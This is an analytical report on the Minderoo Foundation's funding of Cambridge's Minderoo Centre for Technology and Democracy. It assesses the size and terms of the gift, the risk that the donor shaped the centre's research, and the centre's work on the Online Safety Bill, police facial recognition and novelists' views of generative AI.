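# The Minderoo Foundation's Funding of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge

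## Who gave the money, who received it, and what it was meant to achieve

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the power of technology companies and its effects on democracy, work and the environment. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity that Andrew and Nicola Forrest founded in 2001, paid for it. The money was part of an initial A$20 million that the foundation gave to programmes at five universities in 2020. The centre formally launched in September 2021, and a new gift followed in July 2026. The foundation wanted research that did not depend on the technology industry's money, and hoped it would lead to stricter laws for large technology companies, stronger rights for workers and technology designed with the public in mind.

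### The foundation and its wealth

Andrew Forrest made his fortune in iron ore through Fortescue Metals Group. The foundation is funded by dividends from its Fortescue shares, support from the family's private business group Tattarang, and gifts from the Forrests. They gave A$520 million in 2020 and about A$1.78 billion over four years, according to the Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2020).

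At 30 June 2020, about six weeks before the university programmes became public, the foundation had net assets of A$1.87 billion, up from A$1.35 billion a year earlier. It spent A$111.4 million in that financial year, excluding roughly A$199 million of medical equipment that it bought early in the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly on behalf of the Australian government. The audited accounts in the Minderoo Foundation's *2020/21 Financial Report* (2021) give the same totals for 2020 and show net assets of A$2.61 billion by June 2021. In that second year, the foundation received A$501 million in donations and spent about A$145 million.

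The A$20 million for the universities was less than a fifth of one year of the foundation's ordinary spending. The foundation already had projects with 21 universities, and its ten programmes in 2020 covered subjects that included modern slavery, ocean health, childhood cancer and plastic waste. Technology did get some priority, as the foundation counted its grants to "funding networks" in that field among its largest areas of expenditure for the year.

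### What the foundation thought was wrong

The Cambridge money came from Frontier Technology, the foundation's programme for making large technology companies accountable. Its staff set out their reasoning in the 2020 report. A few powerful and secretive companies had spent a decade collecting data about people, which they used to build machine-learning products, software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The companies promoted these products as a way to make better decisions in every part of society, but nobody could reliably predict or explain what the products would do. Police arrested the wrong people, governments penalised welfare recipients by mistake, employers turned applicants away without a reason, and banks refused loans because of faulty credit data.

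The other half of the diagnosis was legal. Julia Powles, the law professor who designed the university network, argued that technology companies were exempt from the obligations that other industries accept. She said in the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) that "no jurisdiction in the world" governed them effectively. The European Union's general data protection law had applied for two years by then, so her claim depends largely on the word "effectively". Her point was more about results than statutes, and one can accept it while recognizing that the industry had some rules.

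Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, explained at the launch why it had turned to universities. She said the foundation had looked at existing work on the ethics of digital technology and AI and found "a massive problem of industry capture". This means that research depends on money from the companies it studies, which may bias its questions or findings. Even without falsifying anything, a scholar with a grant from a search engine company might choose a topic other than search advertising.

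In the announcement, which Social TV reprinted as *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, David's remedy was to support and publicise "key experts and activists" who had been "unflinching" in their analysis of the industry, and to put them in touch with one another. She gave no figures for how much research the industry had captured, so her statement is better evidence of the foundation's motive than of the state of the field.

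The remedy partly fits the problem, because a researcher funded by an iron ore fortune is free to offend Google or Facebook. The separation is incomplete, though, since the foundation also holds a globally balanced portfolio of listed investments, which would ordinarily include technology shares. The remedy also could not supply neutrality. The foundation sought out people who had already criticised the industry in public, so a critical report from one of them was to be expected, and the quality of its evidence matters more than its tone.

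### Three aims, and how well they work as a yardstick

In 2020 the foundation gave Frontier Technology three aims. These are the natural standard for judging the grant, because they record what the foundation wanted when it decided to pay. Some can be checked much more fully than others.

"Tackling lawlessness" meant increasing the number of jurisdictions with new laws, policies and practices that effectively govern large technology companies and protect human rights. The reasoning, as Cashman (2021) explained in *How the "Future Says_" Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, was that much of what the industry does is legal only because nobody has written the rules. An outsider could count new laws, but legislation has many causes, so the count could rise steeply without help from any of the five universities. The foundation also set no target number in its report.

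"Empowering workers" meant giving expertise and support to existing workers' rights groups in places where technology was changing jobs fastest. The foundation could provide all of this without workers gaining anything. As an example of the workers it had in mind, Cashman cited content moderators, the low-paid staff who screen out obscene or violent posts.

"Reimagining tech" meant using art, communications and innovation to put communities and the public interest "back in the driver's seat". The aim was to change how people picture the future, but the foundation named no measure of whether this had happened, so it is hard to say what would count as failure.

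All three belonged to the whole programme, and Cambridge took on a narrower job. The centre's mission was to study what digital technologies mean for constitutional democracy and to provide evidence for policy. The University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* listed five emphases for what it called a five-year programme:

- public ignorance about the effects of technology, with a plan to train journalists alongside the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and the *Economist*
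- the future of work
- the environmental cost of digital technology
- trust and accountability in the industry
- creative uses of technology that might revive democracy

Work and accountability closely match the foundation's aims, and the last item resembles "reimagining tech". The environment appears in none of the three aims, which suggests that the Cambridge researchers had some room to set their own agenda. By 2022 the centre had reduced the list to four themes, and the creative uses of technology were no longer a separate theme. It is fair to judge the centre on whether it produced sound evidence on these subjects and whether lawmakers, workers or the public used it, but unreasonable to hold one centre responsible for the number of jurisdictions with new technology laws.

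The Minderoo Foundation's emphasis soon changed, and its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) gave Frontier Technology three new headings: transparency, accountability and rights. Its main achievements that year were campaigns. It had paid the advocacy group Reset Australia for research showing that Facebook let advertisers target children as young as 13 with gambling, alcohol and vaping products. It had also supported California's Silenced No More Act, which restricts non-disclosure agreements that silence victims of discrimination and harassment at work. The report listed the Cambridge centre as one of nine collaborators. The foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) set out a mission to "dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society" through methods that included shareholder activism, protection for whistleblowers and collective bargaining with Google on behalf of small Australian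 publishers.

This was partly the plan from the start. The foundation wrote in 2020 that Frontier Technology would become a "unit of advocacy excellence" while its researchers built the intellectual case. Under this plan, the universities would supply evidence and the foundation would campaign with it. But a donor that campaigns well on its own, using commissioned research that takes only months, may come to question whether it needs a university centre.

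### The five university programmes

The foundation called its group of university programmes the Tech Impact Network. It had five members:

- The University of Cambridge hosted the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the first of the five.
- The University of Western Australia, in the foundation's home city of Perth, received A$4.8 million for the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, a group in its law school that Powles directed and that led the work on regulation.
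- The University of California, Los Angeles received US$2.9 million for the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power, under the internet scholars Safiya Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, as MyNewsLA's *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020) reported.
- New York University had the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society, and its Minderoo Research Professor was Meredith Whittaker, who had helped to lead labour organising at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute, according to The Nation's *Meredith Whittaker*.
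- The University of Oxford put its gift into the Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance, which offered experimental grants for research and public engagement.

The Perth lab also had a project on private law remedies at the University of Sydney, one on public law protections at the Australian National University, and one on data in professional sport with the Australian Academy of Science.

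The Cambridge centre was the first in the network, and Andrew Forrest later called it the "inaugural node". The Perth lab coordinated the others, and the foundation described it as the "lighthouse centre" for all Frontier Technology research. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* calls Powles the architect of the network. She had worked at both Cambridge and New York University before moving to Perth in 2019, which may help to explain why those two universities were chosen.

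The members were quite different, so comparing their output would take some care. Cambridge had a standing team with its own research programme, while Oxford had a fund for other people's projects. The fund was part of the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, which planned to bring scholars together with developers and users of AI in business and government. That approach was friendlier to industry than David's remarks would suggest.

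### How the Cambridge centre began

The centre's first home was CRASSH, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Cambridge created CRASSH in 2001 so that scholars from different faculties could work together and build links with the sciences. Its director in 2020 was Steven Connor, a professor of English. Connor founded the new centre that year with John Naughton, a senior research fellow at CRASSH, as Naughton recounts on his blog, Memex 1.1.

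Naughton trained as a systems engineer and wrote a history of the internet and a technology column for the *Observer*. In the foundation's 2020 report he argued that regulators had no "single magic bullet" against the large companies, but that researchers now understood where to apply pressure: "The pinch point is the business model." He became chair of the centre's advisory board. His blog lists him as an investor in technology start-ups. This is far from dependence on the large companies the centre studies, but few people who know the industry well have no ties to it.

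He had already run two projects on related subjects at CRASSH. He directed Conspiracy and Democracy with the historian Richard Evans and the political scientist David Runciman. It ran from 2013 to 2018 and was funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. He directed Technology and Democracy with Runciman alone. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor John Naughton* dates that project from 2014 to 2016, although its events continued until November 2017.

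The second project looks very much like an early version of the centre. Its researchers asked whether privacy could survive surveillance by states and companies, how democracies would cope if computers displaced middle-class jobs, and how lawmakers could keep pace with technical change. Its publications, listed in CRASSH's *Technology and Democracy*, include written evidence to parliamentary committees on the Investigatory Powers Bill, the surveillance legislation that became law in 2016, and a submission from Naughton to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in 2017. Philanthropic money also funded this project.

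The Minderoo gift revived and enlarged a line of research at Cambridge whose earlier funding had run out. Some of the work would probably have gone on without the gift, since Naughton had his column and Runciman his chair in politics. But a staffed centre with several years of money is harder to imagine without a donor of this kind, and the foundation can fairly take credit for making it possible.

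Some accounts date the centre to 2020 and others to 2021, and both dates are right. CRASSH (2020) described itself as the centre's host in an entry for 13 August 2020, the day UCLA announced its own award. The centre also had a mission and a donor by then, but it did not formally launch until September 2021. On 23 September it announced that Gina Neff, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute who studied data and the future of work, would be its executive director. The foundation knew her work because she had led *AI @ Work*, a report it released when the Oxford fund opened.

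Neff described the task in stronger terms than the 2020 founding mission, which covered research and evidence for policy. In the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021), she spoke of "asserting the primacy of democratic values over corporate interests" and promised to "campaign for fundamental change globally".

The gap between the two dates affects any comparison of the centre's output with its cost. In the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022), which covers April 2021 to March 2022, Neff called that period the "first full year in operation" and counted a team of eight. If the five-year programme began in August 2020, the centre spent much of the first year setting up, and an average over all five years will understate its annual output once it was running.

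## The size and terms of the first gift, and the donor's influence

The foundation paid the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy £800,000 in the year to March 2023, according to the centre's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). Neither the centre's annual reports nor the foundation's accounts for 2020-21 give a total for the first gift. Five payments of that size would make £4 million. This is a rough guess from a single year, but a better guide than dividing up the network's A$20 million.

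### One year of accounts

The centre's accounts for April 2022 to March 2023, to the nearest pound, were as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance from the previous year | £369,876 |
| Minderoo Foundation | £800,000 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | £105,000 |
| Bank interest | £7,570 |
| **Total available** | **£1,282,447** |
| Staff | £649,221 |
| Travel, events, communications and project costs | £43,327 |
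| **Total spent** | **£692,548** |
| **Left at the end of the year** | **£589,899** |

Almost 94% of the spending went on staff. None was listed for office space or university overheads, so Cambridge may have paid for those itself, and the full cost of the centre was probably higher than £693,000.

The money left over would have funded the centre for about ten months, though some of it was probably Red Cross money for a project whose researcher started only in September 2023. The centre had begun the year with £370,000 in hand, so the foundation's earlier payments had more than covered the set-up period and the first team of eight. If that earlier period cost even half as much as 2022-23, the foundation had given at least £1.5 million by March 2023.

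The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's finances in the other years are harder to reconstruct, even though the centre wants technology companies to be more open. The online text of its 2021-22 report has similar financial headings with no figures under them, and its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) has no accounts page.

### What the network total can and cannot tell us

The announcement that Social TV reprinted gave the network's A$20 million as US$14 million. At that exchange rate, UCLA's US$2.9 million was about A$4.1 million, which leaves an average of about A$4 million for each of the other four universities. Also subtracting the University of Western Australia's A$4.8 million leaves roughly A$11 million for Cambridge, New York University and Oxford, an average of A$3.7 million each, or about £2 million at the time.

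Cambridge probably received more than the average. Five payments of £800,000 would come to about A$7 million, nearly twice that. This would fit within the network total and leave about A$4 million for New York and Oxford, and Oxford was running a grant scheme rather than employing a research team. The foundation also called the A$20 million "initial" grants, so later payments may have been additional. It had no reason to split the money equally, since the programmes did such different things and Perth led them.

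The Minderoo Foundation's accounts for 2020-21 show the most that the early payments could have been. Frontier Technology spent A$8.4 million in the year to June 2020 and A$8.2 million the following year, but the accounts do not break this down by university. Across all its programmes, the foundation gave A$12.3 million to recipients outside Australia in the second year. A payment of £800,000, about A$1.4 million, would have been small for the foundation as a whole but a sixth of Frontier Technology's annual spending.

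The note on future commitments in those accounts mentions A$11.5 million for the University of Western Australia over two years, and no other university. This may mean that the foundation could have stopped paying Cambridge without breaking a binding promise, which would matter a good deal for the centre's independence. But the note is weak evidence, because the foundation prepared these accounts for its own directors and to meet charity law, with limited disclosure, and may have left out smaller sums.

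### The terms

Two terms are clear. The money was for five years, and the foundation's name went on the centre.

Five years is a fairly long time for a research grant, and the length protects researchers because they do not have to please the donor every year. This protection weakens as the grant nears its end. Because the centre carries the foundation's name, the foundation gets some of the credit whenever a newspaper quotes the centre, and a scandal at either would embarrass the other. But readers can also see from the name who paid, which they often cannot with a company's research grant.

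The gift agreement would show whether there were other conditions, such as a right to see drafts or a say in choosing the director. It might be obtainable under freedom of information law. King's College London disclosed that a Hong Kong donor gave £6 million in 2011 and £5 million in 2020 for its Lau China Institute, but it withheld the agreements. A tribunal ruled that the college could not rely on commercial interests to withhold them, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Harrison v Information Commissioner*. Rulings at that level do not bind later tribunals, but this one would help someone who asked Cambridge for the Minderoo agreement.

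Cambridge might still resist disclosing the gift's size and conditions. Varsity's *Ex-VC Stephen Toope lobbied Government to conceal donations* reports an allegation that Toope, who was vice-chancellor when the centre began, wanted the identities of foreign benefactors kept confidential because disclosure could damage fundraising. In this case, the benefactor's identity is already public.

### The donor's own disputes

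The foundation was fighting technology companies while it paid for research on them. It says its collective bargaining with Google had won a commercial agreement for small Australian publishers by 2022. It also used shareholder activism, in which investors put critical proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting.

Andrew Forrest also had a personal dispute with Meta, Facebook's owner. Scammers had used his image in Facebook advertisements for fake investments, and he sued the company in California. He also began a criminal prosecution of it in Western Australia in 2022. Australia's federal prosecutors dropped the criminal case in April 2024 for lack of evidence. In June 2024 a US federal judge allowed the civil suit to proceed, and declined at that stage to accept Meta's defence that American law shields platforms from liability for other people's content.

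Foundation executives also sat on the centre's advisory board. In 2021-22 its nine members included Sarah Wynn-Williams, then chief executive of the foundation's Frontier Technology initiative and earlier a policy director at Facebook, and Julia Powles, whose lab in Perth the foundation funded. Neither was on the board a year later, when it had seven members and nobody from the foundation. By March 2024 it again included a foundation executive, Emma McDonald, the acting executive director of impact missions.

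Three board members also had ties to the news business in 2021-22. Emily Bell was a trustee of the Scott Trust, which owns the *Guardian*, Richard Danbury sat on the trust's complaints panel, and John Naughton wrote for the *Observer*. Publishers have their own dispute with Google and Facebook over money, and the foundation had taken the publishers' side in Australia. More of the board's members had a connection to the platforms' opponents than their mostly academic titles indicate, though this does not make anyone's research wrong.

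### Can this donor bend research as industry money can?

The foundation's worry about industry capture applies equally to a donor who is suing Meta. If a researcher at the centre found that Facebook screened scam advertisements fairly well, the finding would be useful to Meta's lawyers. The researcher might then wonder how it would affect the next grant, even if nobody at the foundation said anything.

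The pressure is probably weaker than it would be with a company's money. A company that pays for research on its own business has income at stake, whereas the Forrests would be about as rich whatever Cambridge concluded about Facebook. But they still have an interest in winning arguments and perhaps a lawsuit, which pushes towards harsher findings about technology companies.

One reply is that an advisory board only advises. Gina Neff ran the centre as executive director, inside a university institute with its own management. A board member can suggest a subject, introduce a contact or hear about a project early, but cannot normally hire researchers or stop a publication. This is a good answer to the charge of control but a weaker one to the charge of influence, because people listen to someone who represents the source of most of their budget.

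The University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025) offers some formal protection against donor influence. Money does not count as a donation if the funder keeps control over how the university uses it, including academic appointments, or has privileged access to results or exclusive rights to publish them. The vice-chancellor must accept any gift above £100,000, and a university committee examines the source of any gift of £4 million or more. If the guess of £4 million is right, the first Minderoo gift would have been just large enough for the committee to examine, though the rules in force in 2020 may have been different.

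Those rules let the donor decide what the money is for, so a foundation can fund a centre on the power of technology companies and insist that it stay on that subject. According to the rules, the idea for a project usually comes from the university rather than the donor. The Minderoo gift is a mixed case because the line of research began at Cambridge but the plan for a network did not.

The foundation took a closer interest in individual projects at the University of Oxford, where it had a sister fund. Under Oxford's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2020), applicants' forms, which could contain details of their past and future work, were shared with the foundation so that it could "review applications for funding". The agreement does not give the foundation a vote or a veto, and it did not apply to Cambridge.

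Pointing to the centre's other funders is the weakest reply to concerns about the donor's influence in the early years. In 2022-23 the foundation provided about 88% of the centre's new money, and nearly all the rest came from the Red Cross for a particular programme. The reply is stronger for the following year. The Red Cross money supported a full-time researcher on technology in humanitarian work, and another researcher worked full time on AI4TRUST, a European Union project on disinformation with 17 partner organisations. The centre also joined the Digital Good Network, which has £4 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder. These projects' large totals cover whole consortia, so they give little indication of how much money reached Cambridge.

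A centre also remains dependent on the donor who pays its core staff even when it has outside grants for particular projects. If the foundation had withdrawn, most of the centre would have been in trouble, compared with one programme if the Red Cross had withdrawn.

### What steering would look like

The best evidence of donor influence would be a clause in the gift agreement giving the foundation a say over subjects or drafts. Board minutes might show that Wynn-Williams or McDonald had asked for a project or objected to one. A researcher might complain that a finding favourable to Meta had been removed from a report. The centre's published reports and accounts contain nothing of this kind, though a centre's own annual report would be unlikely to include it.

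Some of the centre's work overlapped with the foundation's priorities, which may reflect the donor's influence. In its 2022 report the foundation announced a fund to study the "metaverse", the virtual worlds that Meta was promoting, and its likely effects on women and children. The centre listed "extended reality", which covers virtual and augmented reality, among its research subjects for 2023, though it had not been one of its original five emphases, and published a report on harms in the metaverse within the following year. The centre also hosted Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, in May 2022, the same year the foundation chose whistleblower protection as a priority.

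I do not think either overlap proves much on its own. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021, so much of the field was writing about the metaverse, and almost any centre on technology and democracy would have been glad to have Haugen. The metaverse report would be stronger evidence of the donor's influence if the foundation's new fund had paid for it, or if someone at the foundation had proposed it.

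Much of the centre's other work had no obvious use in the foundation's disputes with Google and Meta. Its researchers studied Dutch protests against data centres, the carbon footprint of undersea cables and the working conditions of people who provide captions and other support for disabled colleagues. This is some evidence that the foundation was not directing research towards those disputes.

Research that embarrassed the donor would be a harder test of the centre's independence. Fortescue runs driverless trucks in its iron ore mines, a natural subject for a centre that studies automation and work, but none of the three annual reports mentions a project on them. There are innocent reasons for this, since the centre has a team of eight in Cambridge and the mines are in Western Australia. Still, a critical study of the trucks would have done more for the centre's reputation for independence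 than any rule about gifts.

The foundation's most likely influence was its choice of scholars, made before the centre had published anything. It gave several years of funding to people whose views it already liked, and people chosen that way need little direction.

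## What the centre produced on technology companies and AI

By 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy had chosen four research themes: public understanding of digital technology, the future of work, the environmental impact of computing, and trust between society and technology. In its first full year it published three reports and took part in more than 20 events, which drew over 1,000 people. These figures don't measure whether anyone used the research. Three pieces of work, on a bill in Parliament, police use of facial recognition, and copyright law for AI, are easier to judge because each was aimed at a decision others had to make.

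### The Online Safety Bill

The British government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021 that would make social media companies and search engines protect their users from illegal and harmful material. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would enforce it. A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft that autumn. The centre says that the committee's chair, Damian Collins, and clerk asked it to hold a workshop with them.

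The two-hour workshop took place in October 2021. Its 32 attendees came from the committee, the government department in charge of the bill, Ofcom, campaign groups, technology companies and universities. They concentrated on safety by design, which means that a company deals with dangers while building a product instead of waiting to remove harmful posts. For instance, a video app might by default stop strangers from messaging children. The centre then sent the committee a report as written evidence.

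The invitation came within weeks of the centre's formal launch, when it had published very little. It probably had more to do with the reputations of Gina Neff and John Naughton than with any research the foundation had funded. But the foundation's money did pay for a team with time to organise the event and write it up.

The centre says that the committee acknowledged the workshop at the start of its report and adopted many of the written recommendations. The three it names are clear and detailed definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers, and help from marginalised groups in drawing up codes of conduct. Almost any witness might have asked for the first two, so this overlap is weak evidence that the centre influenced the committee. The acknowledgement is better evidence, at least that the committee paid attention to the centre's work.

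The committee's report, published in December 2021, took up the workshop's main subject and called for a mandatory code of practice on safety by design. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, does not require a separate code of that kind, but its opening section states that regulated services should be "safe by design". The government added that section in the House of Lords in July 2023, after many other people had pressed for it. Australia's online safety regulator had been promoting the idea since 2018, before the workshop took place.

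The three named recommendations had mixed success. The Act defines harm briefly, as physical or psychological harm. Before it passed, ministers dropped the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, which had caused much of the argument over definitions. Ofcom received extensive powers, and must consult experts on equality and human rights before it issues codes. The centre may have helped, but the Act would probably look much the same without the centre's work.

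### The audit of police facial recognition

The centre's 2022 audit was more original. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow with a computer science degree from Stanford, spent a year on it under Neff's supervision. The full report is 151 pages long. Radiya-Dixit and Neff also presented the work in a paper, *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2023), at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

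Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a watchlist of known faces. Radiya-Dixit examined three uses of it by police in England and Wales:

- South Wales Police's live trial from 2017 to 2019, in which cameras scanned passing crowds, and which the Court of Appeal ruled unlawful in 2020
- the Metropolitan Police's live trial in London from 2016 to 2019
- South Wales Police's trial of a mobile phone app from December 2021 to March 2022

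She judged them with a four-part scorecard of questions, which she described at the launch event, recorded in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022). One part covered compliance with the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act. Another covered the software's accuracy, including whether it worked worse for some groups. The other two covered how officers used the results and who supervised them. More than 30 people and organisations, including police bodies, commented on the standards.

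An assessor can score each question, but Radiya-Dixit gave no overall marks at the launch, reporting simply that all three deployments had failed. That result leaves out her finding that police practice had improved over time, and it does not show how close the phone trial came to passing.

The audit found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, with a watchlist that included people who had been arrested but never convicted. Judging by the available meeting notes, the force's ethics body had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The Metropolitan Police had evaluated its software for bias but kept the results private. It had published some demographic data, but ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* quotes the audit's finding that the force did not record a demographic breakdown of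 the people it stopped, searched or arrested. Without one, outsiders cannot check for racial profiling.

The Metropolitan Police replied that it would have welcomed a chance to show the researchers its latest data and legal framework. It told Tech Monitor that the courts had recognised a legal basis for the technology, and that officers had used it to arrest people for serious assaults and drug offences. South Wales Police said that the court case had helped it make its use of the technology "responsible, proportionate and fair", and that it was testing improvements.

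The Metropolitan Police had a point about the age of the evidence. Its trial had ended more than three years before the audit appeared, and it had started regular use in January 2020 under new published policies. Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the audit at its launch but said police still faced statistics that were four or five years old. The South Wales live trial had also ended in 2019, and a court had already ruled against it, which left the phone trial as the only one that was both recent and largely unexamined.

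The phrase "minimum ethical and legal standards", which the centre used in its publicity, is somewhat ambiguous. Neff told Tech Monitor that the standards were benchmarks, not legal requirements. A police force could therefore fail the audit without breaking the law, for example by not consulting the public. Because outsiders have to rely mainly on published documents, a low score may mean that a force acted badly or that it disclosed too little, which is also a real fault but a different one.

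The audit report supported a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces, but its findings alone do not justify one. A force that fails because it has no proper ethics committee could set one up. To justify a ban, one must also argue that no realistic safeguards would be enough, or that the benefits are too small to justify the intrusion. Neff did argue that the risks were "far greater than any small benefit", but the scorecard was not designed to measure how much crime the cameras prevent or solve.

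#### What happened next

The police expanded their use of the technology. According to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023), the National Physical Laboratory tested South Wales Police's software and found settings at which it showed no bias by gender, age or ethnicity, and the force resumed live use in April 2023. The centre's researchers answered that accuracy and bias were only part of the problem, and that people also needed to know how the cameras changed policing and affected communities. Their reply was reasonable, but the tests weakened one of the audit's complaints. South Wales and Gwent police launched a phone app for facial recognition in December 2024.

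In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, finished its own audit of those two forces and said it was "encouraged", as Computer Weekly reported. It had agreed the scope with the forces beforehand, whereas Radiya-Dixit designed her scorecard for use by people independent of the police. The regulator presumably had more access to internal information, but the forces could not exclude any of Radiya-Dixit's questions.

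The courts have also become more favourable to police use of live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, who works with young people affected by violence, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on the technology, but the High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judges found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026) explains that the claimants objected to how much discretion officers had, and did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in itself. An appeal was expected.

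On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Under the proposals, described in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use the cameras only when intelligence suggested that wanted people might be in an area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. This is close to what Sampson asked for in 2022, when he said ethical oversight needed the power to halt something. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition.

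To support the expansion, the Home Office cites figures from Croydon in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Overall crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. A before-and-after comparison of one area cannot show that the cameras caused the fall, but the arrests make Neff's "small benefit" harder to defend than it was in 2022.

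The ban the audit proposed is less likely now than when the centre published the audit, but several of the safeguards it recommended may soon become law. The centre can claim only a small share of the credit for those safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had commissioned a legal review that earlier in 2022 found the existing protections "not fit for purpose", and a House of Lords committee had also criticised the lack of legislation. The scorecard was the audit's more distinctive contribution, and a campaign group or regulator could reuse it on a newer deployment.

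### The survey of novelists

The centre's research on generative AI, software that produces text or images from instructions, reached a much wider audience. On 20 November 2025 Clementine Collett, a research fellow at the centre, published a report on how this software was affecting fiction writers. She held focus groups and ran an anonymous survey of 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who worked in fiction publishing.

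The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* gives the main results for the novelists:

| Novelists' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to end up entirely replacing their work | 51% |
| Their work has been used to train AI without permission or payment | 59% |
| Generative AI has already reduced their income | 39% |
| They expect it to reduce their future income | 85% |

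The 51% figure is a forecast by people who know a lot about novels but not necessarily about AI, and who have strong reasons to be anxious. It is poor evidence of what will happen to the profession, though good evidence of its morale. The 39% figure concerns something that has already happened, often the loss of other paid work that had supported novelists' writing. But a novelist who loses a copywriting client may not know whether the client switched to AI or just cut the budget.

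The 59% figure depends on what counts as knowing. Authors can look up their titles in searchable lists of pirated books that AI companies have used, so many of the answers are probably well founded. But finding a title in a pirate library does not prove that a particular company trained a model on it.

The sample is also small. Even if Collett had drawn 258 novelists at random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so "just over half" could be anywhere from 45% to 57%. People who are worried about AI may also be more likely to fill in a survey about it. A fair amount of such bias would not overturn the 85% finding, but it might overturn the claim that a majority expect replacement.

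Collett's policy advice depended less on the exact numbers. She recommended against a copyright exception, proposed by the government in December 2024, that would let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Her argument, which rests on consent and payment, is that an author who has to find and refuse every developer is in a weaker position than one whom developers must ask. Supporters of an exception reply that negotiating with millions of owners is impractical, and that developers would otherwise train their models in other countries. A survey showing that novelists dislike the exception cannot measure how much investment Britain would lose without it.

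The report reached people who could influence the outcome. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd, who leads Pan Macmillan's work on AI, told authors and illustrators that the publisher understood their fears. The centre's work also led to a discussion in January 2026 among 20 writers, publishers, lawyers, parliamentarians and others, which the Institute for the Future of Work described in *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026). In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option on copyright and AI. That was the direction Collett wanted, but musicians, authors and publishers had campaigned against the exception for more than a year, and her report came late in that campaign.

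### Women's work, the environment and misinformation

Collett had worked with Neff before, when they helped write a report on AI and women's working lives. It was published on International Women's Day in March 2022 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations cultural agency UNESCO and the Inter-American Development Bank. The report covered opportunities and dangers, including the effects of AI on care and domestic work. It appeared eight months before ChatGPT, so it dealt with an earlier generation of AI at work.

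The centre's environmental work began with an international workshop of more than 35 participants and *The Cost of Convenience*, a collection of 12 short "provocations" by academics. Naughton led a team that made an animated film about the emissions from manufacturing a smartphone, which focused on the industry's commitments rather than consumers' habits. In 2022 the centre planned a tool to show AI engineers and policymakers the environmental costs of AI. The essays and the film were meant to draw attention to a neglected subject, not to measure how much energy computing uses.

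The centre was also a partner in a January 2022 Royal Society report on scientific misinformation. The *Financial Times* summarised the report as advising social media sites not to ban misleading content. This suggests that the centre would not support every restriction on technology companies.

### Who paid for the work

The foundation paid for the staff and the institution, but other funders stood behind much of the best-known research.

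| Work | Main source of money |
|---|---|
| Online Safety Bill workshop and evidence | Probably the foundation's core grant |
| Facial recognition audit | Rotary Foundation scholarship for Radiya-Dixit |
| Survey of novelists | BRAID UK, a programme of the public Arts and Humanities Research Council |
| *The Cost of Convenience* and the smartphone film | Probably the foundation's core grant |
| Responsible AI UK | UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder |
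| AI4TRUST | European Union |

Responsible AI UK is a £31 million national programme led from the University of Southampton, and Neff is part of its leadership. AI4TRUST combines automated detection of disinformation with human fact-checking. Both are far larger than the centre, so not everything they produce can be credited to the centre, let alone to the foundation.

The audit and the survey are harder to credit to the foundation. CRASSH's *How ethical and lawful is police use of facial recognition?* states that Rotary funded Radiya-Dixit's work, and Collett had a fellowship from BRAID UK. Both researchers might have found another host, but Neff supervised the audit and co-wrote the conference paper, and the centre organised the launch and dealt with the press. The foundation's money seems to have made these projects better and more visible, but including them when calculating the gift's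 cost per output would be too generous.

### The centre's approach to AI

In their work on AI, the centre's researchers mostly ask about the people and institutions around it, such as whether police use of an AI system is lawful, whether workers lose income, whether authors have a right to refuse, and whether a few companies are gaining too much power. The centre now describes the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies" as a major threat to democracy and the natural environment. It has regrouped its projects around rights and accountability, fair changes to work and the economy, and the protection of democracy.

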